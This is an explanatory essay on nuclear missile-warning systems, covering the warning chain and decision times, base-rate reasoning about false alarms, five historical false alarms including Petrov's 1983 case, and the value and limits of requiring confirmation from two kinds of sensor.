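# Building human skepticism into automated attack warning

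## What does a missile-warning system do, and how can a warning be wrong?

A missile-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command centers that detects missile launches, estimates where the missiles will land and passes the estimate to people who can respond. The United States and the Soviet Union both built such systems during the Cold War because they feared a surprise nuclear strike. Several times, the equipment reported an attack when there was none, and the officers who received the report did not believe it.

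*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's American systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. Engineers are working on machine-learning tools that would do more of the interpreting, and someone will have to decide how much of the operators' skepticism to build into them.

### From the launch to the president

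*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the warning process minute by minute. An infrared satellite can detect the heat of a rocket motor. Within about 30 seconds, a "quick look" report flags a possible launch, and over the next minute and a half a fuller report gives the probable launch point and direction. Software then classifies the event as a threat or not. Duty officers at the command posts can call a conference at this stage, before any radar has detected the missile.

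Radar takes longer to detect a missile because the missile has to climb into the beam. Radars in Greenland, England and Alaska watch for missiles coming over the North Pole, and coastal radars watch for missiles from submarines. Their data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, whose commander reports to the President either high or low confidence that the attack is real.

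| Step, in minutes after launch | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite report gives launch point and direction | 2 | 2 |
| Software classifies the launch | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar detects the same missile | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD commander gives an assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment to order retaliation | 27 | 9 |
| Impact | 30 | 12 |

On these figures, the President has 17 to 21 minutes to decide about a land-based attack and between zero and three minutes to decide about a submarine attack. Marsh allowed three minutes for crews to carry out a launch order, but she thought six more realistic given the shock of receiving a real one. With six, the President would have no time to decide about a submarine attack.

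Other estimates are shorter. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) estimate that the President would have less than 10 minutes of a 30-minute flight. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Marsh's estimate is probably the most generous because she gave each conference about a minute and assumed that communications would work throughout.

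The chain has kept its general shape since 1985. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a standing order from Space Operations Command, requires the units that run the sensors to report to missile warning centers and to NORAD, whose staff send assessments to the President, the Secretary of Defense and Canada's Prime Minister, among others. Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a policy the Department of Defense reaffirmed in 2024 (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*).

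### Why the minutes matter

Launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands, leaves little time to check a warning. A government that planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate later could take hours to check, but missiles in silos are fixed targets, so a President who waits may lose them. According to the National Security Archive (2019), launch on warning and a similar option called launch under attack entered US war plans in the Carter and Reagan years. Marsh used "launch under attack" for a launch that follows confirmation by a second kind of sensor, and "launch on warning" for one that does not wait for that confirmation.

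Better sensors made launch on warning practical. According to another National Security Archive collection, the first ballistic-missile warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, and the infrared satellites of the early 1970s made the option more feasible.

Defenders of prompt launch argue that an enemy has less reason to attack if it cannot hope to destroy the missiles in their silos. Critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) answer that the time pressure could cause an accidental launch. Bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and return to base, but a ballistic missile cannot be recalled once fired. Waiting four more minutes for radar data still leaves time to decide when the attacking missile comes from a silo in Russia, but may use up all the decision time when it comes from a submarine off the coast.

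### Three tasks and their errors

US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, divided the work of warning into three tasks in its Strategic Instruction 534-16 (SI 534-16). The Nautilus Institute, a research organization, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director examined it closely in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). The instruction dates from September 2011, and Hayes cautions that a newer one may have superseded it. The three tasks are not outdated, but some of the hardware in the instruction is no longer in use. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, an infrared constellation that the US military began launching in 1970.

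Detection means picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using features such as the launch's location and heading to work out whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means sending the result to command centers, by data link or by voice, with enough detail to act on.

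According to Strategic Command, how well a crew or a machine performs each of the three tasks depends on how many anomalous reports the command will tolerate. The balance is adjustable, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." For example, if engineers set an infrared detector to report fainter heat sources, it will catch smaller missiles but also report more glints of sunlight. Setting it to ignore faint sources removes the glints but also causes it to miss some missiles.

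The two possible mistakes are false alarms, which are warnings with no attack behind them, and missed attacks, which are real attacks that produce no warning or a warning that people don't believe. With a fixed set of sensors, making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely. Marsh argued that this trade-off always holds, but better sensors can reduce both.

False alarms can begin at any of the three tasks. Detection can fail when a sensor registers a solar reflection as a rocket plume. The system can also detect a real missile but describe the attack incorrectly. Debris can make four or five missiles look like 30, and one launch can appear as two if a satellite and a radar place it in slightly different spots. Notification fails when a faulty computer component causes the system to display missiles that no sensor registered, or when operators release one missile under two track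 numbers. The latter error is common enough that Strategic Command has a name for it, "double release."

Pearl Harbor is the standard example of a missed attack. As Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley recount in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, two American privates picked up more than 50 aircraft on radar, 137 miles out, on the morning of 7 December 1941. They tested the set for faults, found none and reported the contact, but headquarters dismissed the warning, telling them the aircraft were friendly bombers. Nuño and Standley worry that software can also suppress a real warning. When a ground station requires several sensors to agree before it issues a report, it is less likely to issue any report at all. Insiders in the program for detecting nuclear explosions call this effect "silent sensor syndrome."

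### Strategic and theater warning

Strategic Command balances the two errors differently for different users. For strategic warning, which concerns nuclear attack on the United States and its allies, it requires information that is timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous." Space Operations Command acknowledges that the infrared satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning."

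Theater warning serves commanders and troops within range of shorter-range missiles, which have brief flight times. Theater commanders have therefore adopted a strategy the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which they put the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one and openly accept more false reports. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to send a theater missile report, to prevent accidental releases. For the sake of speed, the site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis or war.

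The difference makes sense given the consequences of each error. A false theater alarm sends people to shelter unnecessarily, while a false strategic alarm can, at worst, start a nuclear war. A missing theater alarm can get people killed, as recent events in Ukraine suggest. *U.S. Space-Based Ballistic Missile Early Warning and Ukraine* (Hoffmann, 2026) describes reports from October 2026 that Washington may have stopped sharing early warning and that ballistic missiles then reached Ukrainian cities unnoticed.

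The two kinds of warning still share satellites and ground stations, so a fault in the common equipment can affect both. Hayes also distrusts the word "unambiguous." He argues that real sensor data are usually degraded, and that a procedure that assumes otherwise is likely to mislead the people who follow it.

### Why one sensor is weak evidence

How much an alarm should strengthen a reasonable person's belief that an attack is happening depends on the base rate, meaning how often such attacks occur at all. The base rate for nuclear attack is very low, so most alarms can be false even if the warning system rarely makes mistakes.

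Suppose that a warning system produces one false alarm a year, that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system never misses an attack. Over 1,000 years it will produce about 1,000 false alarms and one true one. Any given alarm then has a probability of about 1 in 1,001, or 0.1%, of being real. In general,

P(attack given an alarm) = *ad* / (*ad* + *f*)

where *a* is the yearly chance of an attack, *d* is the chance that an attack sets off the alarm, and *f* is the number of false alarms a year. Here *a* is 0.001 and both *d* and *f* are 1.

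This imaginary system is right more than 99.99% of the time, because it gives a false alarm in only one of the 17,520 half-hours in a year. The alarm is still almost certainly false, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

Marsh used NORAD's records to estimate about one serious false alarm a year, which gives the example's false-alarm rate some basis. The yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war vary extremely widely, and thinks that even an order-of-magnitude figure might help the debate. If the yearly risk were 1 in 100, an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real.

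The base rate also changes. If the chance of attack on a given day in a severe crisis is 1 in 100, and false alarms still average one a year, an alarm that day is about 78% likely to be real. The sensor and the signal are unchanged, but an officer who dismissed the alarm out of peacetime habit would probably be wrong. False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis, which would lower that figure by an unknown amount. Marsh expected the system's complexity to amplify mistakes once forces go on alert.

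Even a 0.1% chance of nuclear attack justifies reversible steps, such as readying bombers for take-off, but it is a very weak reason to fire missiles.

### How often officers doubted

NORAD's procedures in this period gave officers several chances to question a warning. A missile display conference brought together duty officers to evaluate a possible threat. If they could not rule it out, the NORAD commander called a threat assessment conference, which added senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a missile attack conference with the President, and by 1985 no one had called one. Marsh obtained NORAD's yearly counts of these conferences, which listed routine missile display conferences separately from those held to evaluate possible threats.

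| Year | Routine missile display | Evaluation of possible threats | Threat assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

In total, there were 17,796 routine conferences, 999 that evaluated a possible threat, and six threat assessments. Duty officers met to consider a possible threat about once every two and a half days, and fewer than 1% of those meetings led to a threat assessment. All six assessments were prompted by false alarms. In each case the sensor site, when asked, had no launch on its own display.

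The number of false alarms depends on the definition. Marsh counted six. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, two researchers she criticized, counted every conference that evaluated a possible threat, which would give 999 over these seven years. The larger number is a better measure of the officers' workload than of how close anyone came to war, and its growth is not good evidence that the system was failing. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for calling a conference. Hayes knows of no comparable public figures for the present.

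Some of the habits behind these dismissals look simple enough to program. One is checking a warning against a second sensor. Software can do this with a corroboration rule, which withholds or downgrades a warning until separate evidence supports it. The best-known version is dual phenomenology, which requires that two sensors using different physics, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, both report an attack.

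A plausibility check tests whether a report fits what is known about the world. One such check, the attack-size check, considers the number of missiles reported. Marsh observed that a massive launch strongly indicates a real attack, while a single missile leaves the decision maker in difficulty. According to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reasoned similarly in 1983 when he judged that the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five missiles.

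The remaining habit is refusing to act on odd data. The software equivalent is anomaly rejection, which discards data that do not fit the expected pattern, on the assumption that a strange reading is more likely to come from a fault than from an enemy.

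## What made people disbelieve false warnings of nuclear attack?

Five false warnings, three American, one Soviet and one Russian, left enough evidence to reconstruct why people doubted them. The American evidence is much better, because the Pentagon and Congress investigated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 within months. On the Soviet side, Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found almost no documents about accidents and relied mostly on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews.

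### The moon over Thule, October 1960

The radar station at Thule, Greenland, was the first part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System to come into use. Each of its four fixed antennas sent out two fan-shaped radar beams, one above the other, and a computer estimated the path of any object that crossed them. Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964* reports that the station reached its initial capability on 1 October 1960. It still lacked a tracking radar, which planners wanted partly to reduce false alarms. Builders finished that radar in July 1961.

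On 5 October the station received echoes from the moon, and the system identified them as a possible missile threat. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent more pulses, so it can match the echo to a later pulse and place the source much closer than it is.

Accounts conflict on what the display showed. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes a massive attack reported with 99.9% certainty, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of missiles. A newspaper story from the early 1960s, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, mentions only one missile.

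*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Pentagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses in 1975, is probably the most reliable account. It gives no missile count or duration, but it records that the system predicted no impact points, and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. A ballistic missile has to come down somewhere, and the computer was supposed to calculate where, so a threat with no predicted impact point did not make sense.

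In popular retellings such as Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a NORAD commander named Slemon asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is, learns that he is at the United Nations in New York, and calls off the alert because the Soviets would not bomb their own leader. Wainstein and colleagues do not mention this. If it happened, this plausibility check depended on Khrushchev being in New York at the time.

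### Test data on the screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. It matched because a test scenario simulating such a strike had got into the live warning computer. Checking the size of the attack would have made the warning look more credible.

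*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded through the White House a report in which Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Carter why officers doubted a false warning of attack. Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed things that a real attack could not have produced. They could do this because some sensors sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. The infrared satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. The officers also knew that the satellites and radars were working normally, which mattered because a broken sensor would also have detected nothing.

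An officer at the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference. By Brown's account, its members judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) adds that NORAD staff later told Senator Gary Hart they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Ten fighters still took off, as did the President's airborne command post, though the President was not aboard.

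The officers correctly judged the warning false by comparing the display with the sensors, although they did not know what had gone wrong. Four months of testing did not fully explain the fault either. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and had not established whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

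The warnings of June 1980 were much less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and soon showed 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, says that after six minutes the same display showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

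A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused the false warning. NORAD continually tested its lines to the other command posts by sending filler messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the missile counts would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own missile display stayed clear because the fault occurred after the computers had analyzed the sensor data.

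Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the false alerts for the Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they concluded from interviews with Air Force personnel that every command post had rejected the data within minutes because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in a real launch, and the command posts were receiving significantly different reports.

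Acting on that doubt took longer. Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes of the first false display, even though it had telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and then a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. NORAD's commander confirmed there was none, and the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

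Programmers then made the first attempt to automate this skepticism by modifying the software to recognize the error if it returned. The error returned within three days, on 6 June, while NORAD was running the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the new software did not catch it. Bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

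A simpler change required a check that officers had already been making out of habit. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterward, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. NORAD also removed the missile counts from its filler messages. GAO, the congressional audit office, judged in 1981 that the changes to messages and error checking should prevent a repeat.

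### Petrov's reasons, September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the shift at Serpukhov-15, the center south of Moscow that processed data from Soviet warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes it had reported five in total.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite watched an American missile field in Montana at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen because it dimmed the sunlit background. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches.

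Several checks supported the alarm, so Petrov's doubts had to come from something else. The crew tested the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Chatham House reports that readings from other satellites matched the first one and that the console gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

Stanislav Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning is that he expected a massive American attack, not five missiles. According to Chatham House, he also thought it odd that they would all come from one base.

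He had no confirmation from radar, but this was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because the radars would also have detected nothing in the first several minutes after a real launch. Forden and colleagues put the warning time at about 15 minutes for Soviet radars and perhaps 30 for the satellites. The visual evidence is disputed. Podvig reports that operators could check the picture from the satellite's sensors and that it did not confirm a launch, while Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented visual verification. If the weather did prevent it, the lack of visual confirmation was not evidence for or against an attack.

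Petrov also distrusted the system. The military had formally accepted it for service only in December 1982, and people who worked with it knew that it gave false alarms. Petrov was an engineer who, according to Chatham House, had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The highest reliability rating made him suspicious because he did not think the system could be that reliable under the conditions that night. A less knowledgeable officer would probably have trusted the warning more because of the rating.

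Podvig adds a political judgment to the list. Relations with Washington were very bad, but Petrov still thought a surprise attack unlikely.

Petrov also described a gut feeling that the Americans would not attack in this way. Chatham House treats this feeling as fast, intuitive thinking shaped by his experience with an unreliable system. If so, it overlaps with his other reasons. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, yet he told his superiors that the alarm was false. A program with the same estimate might have abstained, reporting that it could not tell.

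People often say Petrov was also motivated by not wanting to be the man who started a war. Neither Podvig nor Chatham House includes this among his reasons, so it is the least well supported of the six. This motive could have made him demand more evidence before reporting an attack but, unlike the other reasons, it was not itself evidence about whether missiles were coming.

The timing is approximate. Podvig says a few minutes passed between the first alarm and the warning of several missiles, and Chatham House cites an estimate of eight to 15 minutes for checks.

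### The command posts above Petrov

In the popular version of the story, Petrov's decision alone prevented a nuclear war. Podvig argued against this in a 2022 article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. The computer appears to have sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three command posts above Petrov's would have assessed it:

1. the early-warning army, which ran both the satellites and the radars
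2. the Air Defense Forces, then a separate military service
3. the General Staff, the only one of the three with authority to start the procedure for using nuclear weapons

Podvig was certain in 2022 that one of these posts would have recognized the alarm as false. By 2025 he called this only "likely," which fits the evidence better, since there is little record of what the higher posts thought that night. He has found no sign that they were ready to accept the alarm as real. According to one account he cites, alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly.

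He also writes that if the General Staff had believed a warning, it would have called a conference with the political leadership. Together they could have issued a "preliminary command," which connects the launch system but doesn't launch anything. A launch order would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This was in effect a very strict corroboration rule, which the Soviet Union could follow because it planned to retaliate with whatever survived an attack.

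Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves the praise. The system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment, and Petrov had to telephone his superiors and insist that the computer was wrong. He did not know what they would do if he confirmed the alarm. But Podvig's correction gives engineers a second safeguard to copy besides Petrov's good sense, which is an arrangement where the people at one post cannot cause a launch just by believing an alarm.

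### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, detected a large rocket rising from northern Norway. It was a Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the upper atmosphere, and it flew toward the North Pole. According to Postol (2022) in *A Route to Armageddon*, the rocket was planned to peak at about 1,380 kilometers after nearly 12 minutes and come down after 22 minutes, about 1,830 kilometers from the launch site. Podvig writes that, by all indications, the warning system generated an alarm.

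Norway had announced the launch in advance. The alarm most likely happened because the notice never reached the radar operators, and perhaps not their command center either. The rocket was also much bigger than any Norway had launched from the site before, so the operators' experience of earlier launches may not have helped much.

It is unclear who decided the alarm was false, or why. The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget, the "nuclear suitcase" that connects the president to military leaders. Podvig doubts it. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the following day. The familiar scene in which Yeltsin watches the missile and decides not to respond may never have happened. Podvig found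 no account suggesting that anyone issued the preliminary command.

Postol suggests that the Russians could have checked the warning against their satellites for watching American missile fields, which were at full strength in January 1995. A single missile from that direction might have been the start of an attack, because a nuclear explosion high above the radar could blind it before other missiles arrived. But if the satellites detected no launches from the United States, that would have been a good reason for doubt. Postol compares the episode to "the dog that didn't bark." Podvig's account does not establish that anyone made this check.

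### Which doubts could be rules?

The table sorts the grounds for doubt. "Could be a rule now" means only that an engineer could express the ground as a test on data the system is likely to have. Some of those rules would be dangerous. The officers' actual reasons in 1995 are unknown, so the two entries for that year are checks that would have helped.

| Ground for doubt | Episode | Type |
|---|---|---|
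| Working satellites and radars had detected nothing | 1979, 1980 | Already a rule then |
| Operators did not see a launch in the satellite picture | 1983 (disputed) | Already a routine check then |
| The system predicted no impact points | 1960 | Could be a rule now |
| The numbers did not change as in a real launch | 1980 | Could be a rule now |
| Command posts received different numbers | 1980 | Could be a rule now |
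| There were too few missiles | 1983 | Could be a rule now |
| All the missiles came from one base | 1983 | Could be a rule now |
| Radar had not confirmed the launch | 1983 | Could be a rule now, but only after missiles should have reached the beam |
| The launch matched an announced flight | 1995 (notice went astray) | Could be a rule now |
| Satellites saw no launches from US missile fields | 1995 (use unconfirmed) | Could be a rule now |
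| The reliability rating was suspiciously high | 1983 | Knowledge of the equipment |
| The system was new and gave false alarms | 1983 | Knowledge of the equipment |
| A surprise attack was unlikely at the time | 1983 | Political context |
| The Soviet leader was in New York | 1960 (poorly documented) | Political context |
| Gut feeling | 1983 | Probably knowledge of the equipment and political context |
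| Unwillingness to start a war | 1983 (poorly documented) | Moral reluctance |

Checking warnings against working sensors has the best record of leading people to doubt false ones. Hart and Goldwater described this check, called dual phenomenology, as a fundamental and long-standing feature of the American system, and in both 1979 and 1980 it gave officers reason to doubt the warning almost at once. But people had to apply the check themselves, since the software displayed the attack and it was officers who noticed that the sensor readings did not match.

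Comparing the numbers at different command posts also seems fairly safe, since every post should receive roughly the same report of a real attack. Dismissing a warning because it shows only a small attack is riskier, since a real attack could be small.

Petrov's knowledge of the equipment is harder to use. An engineer could program a system to discount its highest rating in awkward lighting, but only after learning that such lighting made the rating unreliable, and by then it would be better to fix the fault. The Soviet Union apparently did so. Forden and colleagues report that from the following year it kept a backup satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one of the two viewing angles would always be free of reflections.

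### The cases are a biased sample

All five alarms were false, so any reason for doubting them led to the right answer, even a bad one. An officer who dismissed every missile warning without looking at it would also have been right each time. A reason for doubt is useful only if it would be less common in a real attack than in a false alarm, and there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to compare. The lack of radar confirmation in Petrov's case was not a useful reason for at least the first several minutes, because radar would not yet have detected a real attack either.

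The famous cases may also be unrepresentative of false alarms. On 3 October 1979, a warning radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts how William Odom, a White House military aide, wondered what to do with his remaining four or five minutes. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired real missiles from near the Kuril Islands in the Pacific. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the predicted path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Both incidents are exceptions to the pattern Marsh described, in which the sensor site's own display showed no launch. In March 1980, officers needed a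 few more minutes of tracking, and disbelieving the sensors would have been a mistake.

People also sometimes believed information they should have doubted. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that one of them obeyed. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner they mistook for an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 269 people on board. According to Chatham House, the fighter pilot had reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but his controllers did not take this as a reason to stop.

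The American investigators also worried that people might disbelieve a real warning. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one "to be ignored." Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion in the command posts even after officers had identified the data as false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. On 3 June it took 32 minutes to close the conference, slightly longer than a land-based missile takes to arrive.

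## How does requiring two kinds of sensor work, and how much does it help?

A missile's engines give off heat while they burn, and its body reflects radio waves throughout its flight. Dual phenomenology uses an infrared satellite to detect the heat and a radar to detect the reflection. Few things other than a rocket produce both signals along the same path, so the second report can be very strong evidence, but only if whatever could cause a false first report would not also cause the second.

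### What each sensor measures

Postol's slides describe how the Defense Support Program satellites picked out a missile. Each satellite swept a line of more than 6,000 infrared detectors across the Earth, returning to each spot every ten seconds. The detectors produced about 34 million readings a second. The satellite threw away the fainter and less important ones and sent about 22,000 a second to the ground, where computers did the rest:

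1. They compared successive readings and removed the background, such as sunlight reflected from clouds.
2. They checked whether the remaining bright points were arranged in space and time like the track of a moving missile.
3. They compared the track's brightness and position with those of known missiles, and estimated the missile's type, launch point, launch time and heading.

The satellite system therefore rejects many false signals before radar is used. The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) is better still. Postol told Resilience Media that it can detect a launch through cloud within seconds of ignition and locate it to within about a kilometer (Hitchcock, 2025, *Hollywood Versus Reality and What A House of Dynamite Gets Right*). But these satellites can't track the missile after its engines stop.

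Other hot or bright things can look like a rocket for a while. Sunlit clouds probably caused Petrov's alarm. Warning satellites also detect aircraft afterburners, and Space Operations Command says that civilian agencies use the same satellites to study wildfires and geologic activity.

A radar can work out an object's position and speed from a series of echoes, and from those its path and likely impact point. It can follow a warhead long after the missile's engines have stopped, but it cannot detect anything below its horizon. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists American early-warning radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland.

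Radars have their own false targets, including the moon in 1960 and the falling rocket body of October 1979. Neither produced the plume of a rocket taking off, and a sunlit cloud does not return radar echoes along a missile's path. Aurora might register on both kinds of sensor, because it emits infrared light and scatters radio waves, but it would have to produce matching tracks in both to pass as a missile.

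### When the second report can arrive

The two reports count as confirmation only if they concern the same missile. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, describes two independent sources "associated with the same event." Software can test this by using the launch point, time and heading reported by the satellite to predict when and where the missile should enter a radar beam, then checking whether the radar detects something at that time and place. A narrower window around the prediction excludes more coincidences but makes the software more likely to reject a genuine match.

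The wait for radar to confirm a satellite warning depends on the type of missile. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater described the expected order of detection in an attack with both submarine and land-based missiles. Satellites would detect all the launches first. Coastal radars would pick up the submarine missiles within minutes, and the northern radars would pick up the land-based missiles several minutes after that. A radar in North Dakota would detect the land-based missiles only near the end of their flight.

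As in Petrov's case, an empty radar screen provides no evidence about whether an attack is real until the missile should have entered the radar's beam, which in Marsh's timeline is at least 5.5 minutes after launch. After that, an empty screen is strong evidence of a false alarm, provided the radar is working. A corroboration rule therefore needs at least three results: confirmed, contradicted and too early to tell. A program that treated "too early" as "contradicted" would wrongly downgrade the warning of every real attack for the first few minutes.

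### Why two satellites are not enough

In stereo coverage, two infrared satellites watch the same area from different angles. Under Strategic Command's instruction on missile warning, a theater warning unit gets the top rating for an area only if the whole area has stereo coverage. Hayes explains that the second angle improves detection, locates the missile in three dimensions and helps identify it.

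A second satellite also removes some false alarms, such as those from reflections off clouds, so the Soviet Union added one in a different orbit after 1983.

But both satellites still measure heat. Both can detect the heat of a large fire, and an error in software they share can affect both reports. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher whom Hitchcock also interviewed, expected overlapping satellites to fill the gap if one broke down. He doubted that they would all miss a launch unless there was a cyberattack or "other common failure." Likewise, stereo coverage protects well against false alarms caused by a fault in one satellite, but less well against those caused by a mistake that infrared sensors tend to make in general.

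### How much a second report adds

Odds make the calculation easier. Odds of 1 to 1,000 mean one real attack for every 1,000 false alarms. If the sensors' errors are independent,

odds after both reports = odds before any report × *L*(satellite) × *L*(radar)

where *L*, the likelihood ratio, is the chance of getting the report during a real attack divided by the chance of getting it when there is no attack. A ratio of 1 means the report tells you nothing.

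The earlier example assumed a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of attack, one satellite false alarm a year and no missed attacks. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the odds that an attack begins in any given one are about 1 to 17.5 million. The satellite always reports a real attack and gives a false alarm in one half-hour out of 17,520, so its likelihood ratio is 17,520. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that an alarm means a real attack, which is the 0.1% probability found before.

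Now suppose that the radar always confirms a real attack, but also wrongly confirms 1 in 10,000 satellite false alarms. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, so it raises the odds that the attack is real from 1:1,000 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, but it is reasonable for pure coincidence. If the radars gave two false attack reports a year at random times, the chance of one falling in any given half-hour would be about 1 in 8,760. Requiring the tracks to match would make a coincidence even rarer.

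The same method shows how much a contradiction lowers the odds of a real attack. If a radar that misses 5% of real attacks detects nothing when a missile should be in its beam, those odds fall to about 1 to 20,000.

### When one cause fools both

The 91% figure depends on the two sensors' errors being independent. If they are not, the denominator of the radar's likelihood ratio becomes the chance that the radar also raises a false alarm *given that the satellite has already raised one*, which can be much higher than the radar's ordinary false-alarm rate.

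Suppose 1% of satellite false alarms have a cause that also produces a false radar report, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The radar would then falsely confirm about 1.01% of satellite false alarms, 1% because of the shared cause and the rest by coincidence. Its likelihood ratio drops from 10,000 to 99, and a report from both sensors is only about 9% likely to be real.

| Share of satellite false alarms that also fool the radar path | False double reports | Chance that a double report is real |
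|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 years | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1 in about 900 years | 48% |
| 1% | 1 in about 100 years | 9% |
| 10% | 1 in about 10 years | 1% |

Better radars would hardly change this. With a 1% share of common causes, even a radar that never agreed by coincidence would raise the chance only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Spending money on finding and removing common causes would raise it far more.

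The second sensor is useful even though the probability of an attack is only 9% after both sensors report one. That is about 90 times the probability after the satellite report alone, and requiring both reports cuts false alarms from one a year to one a century. Even so, a double report is not proof of an attack and is probably a false alarm.

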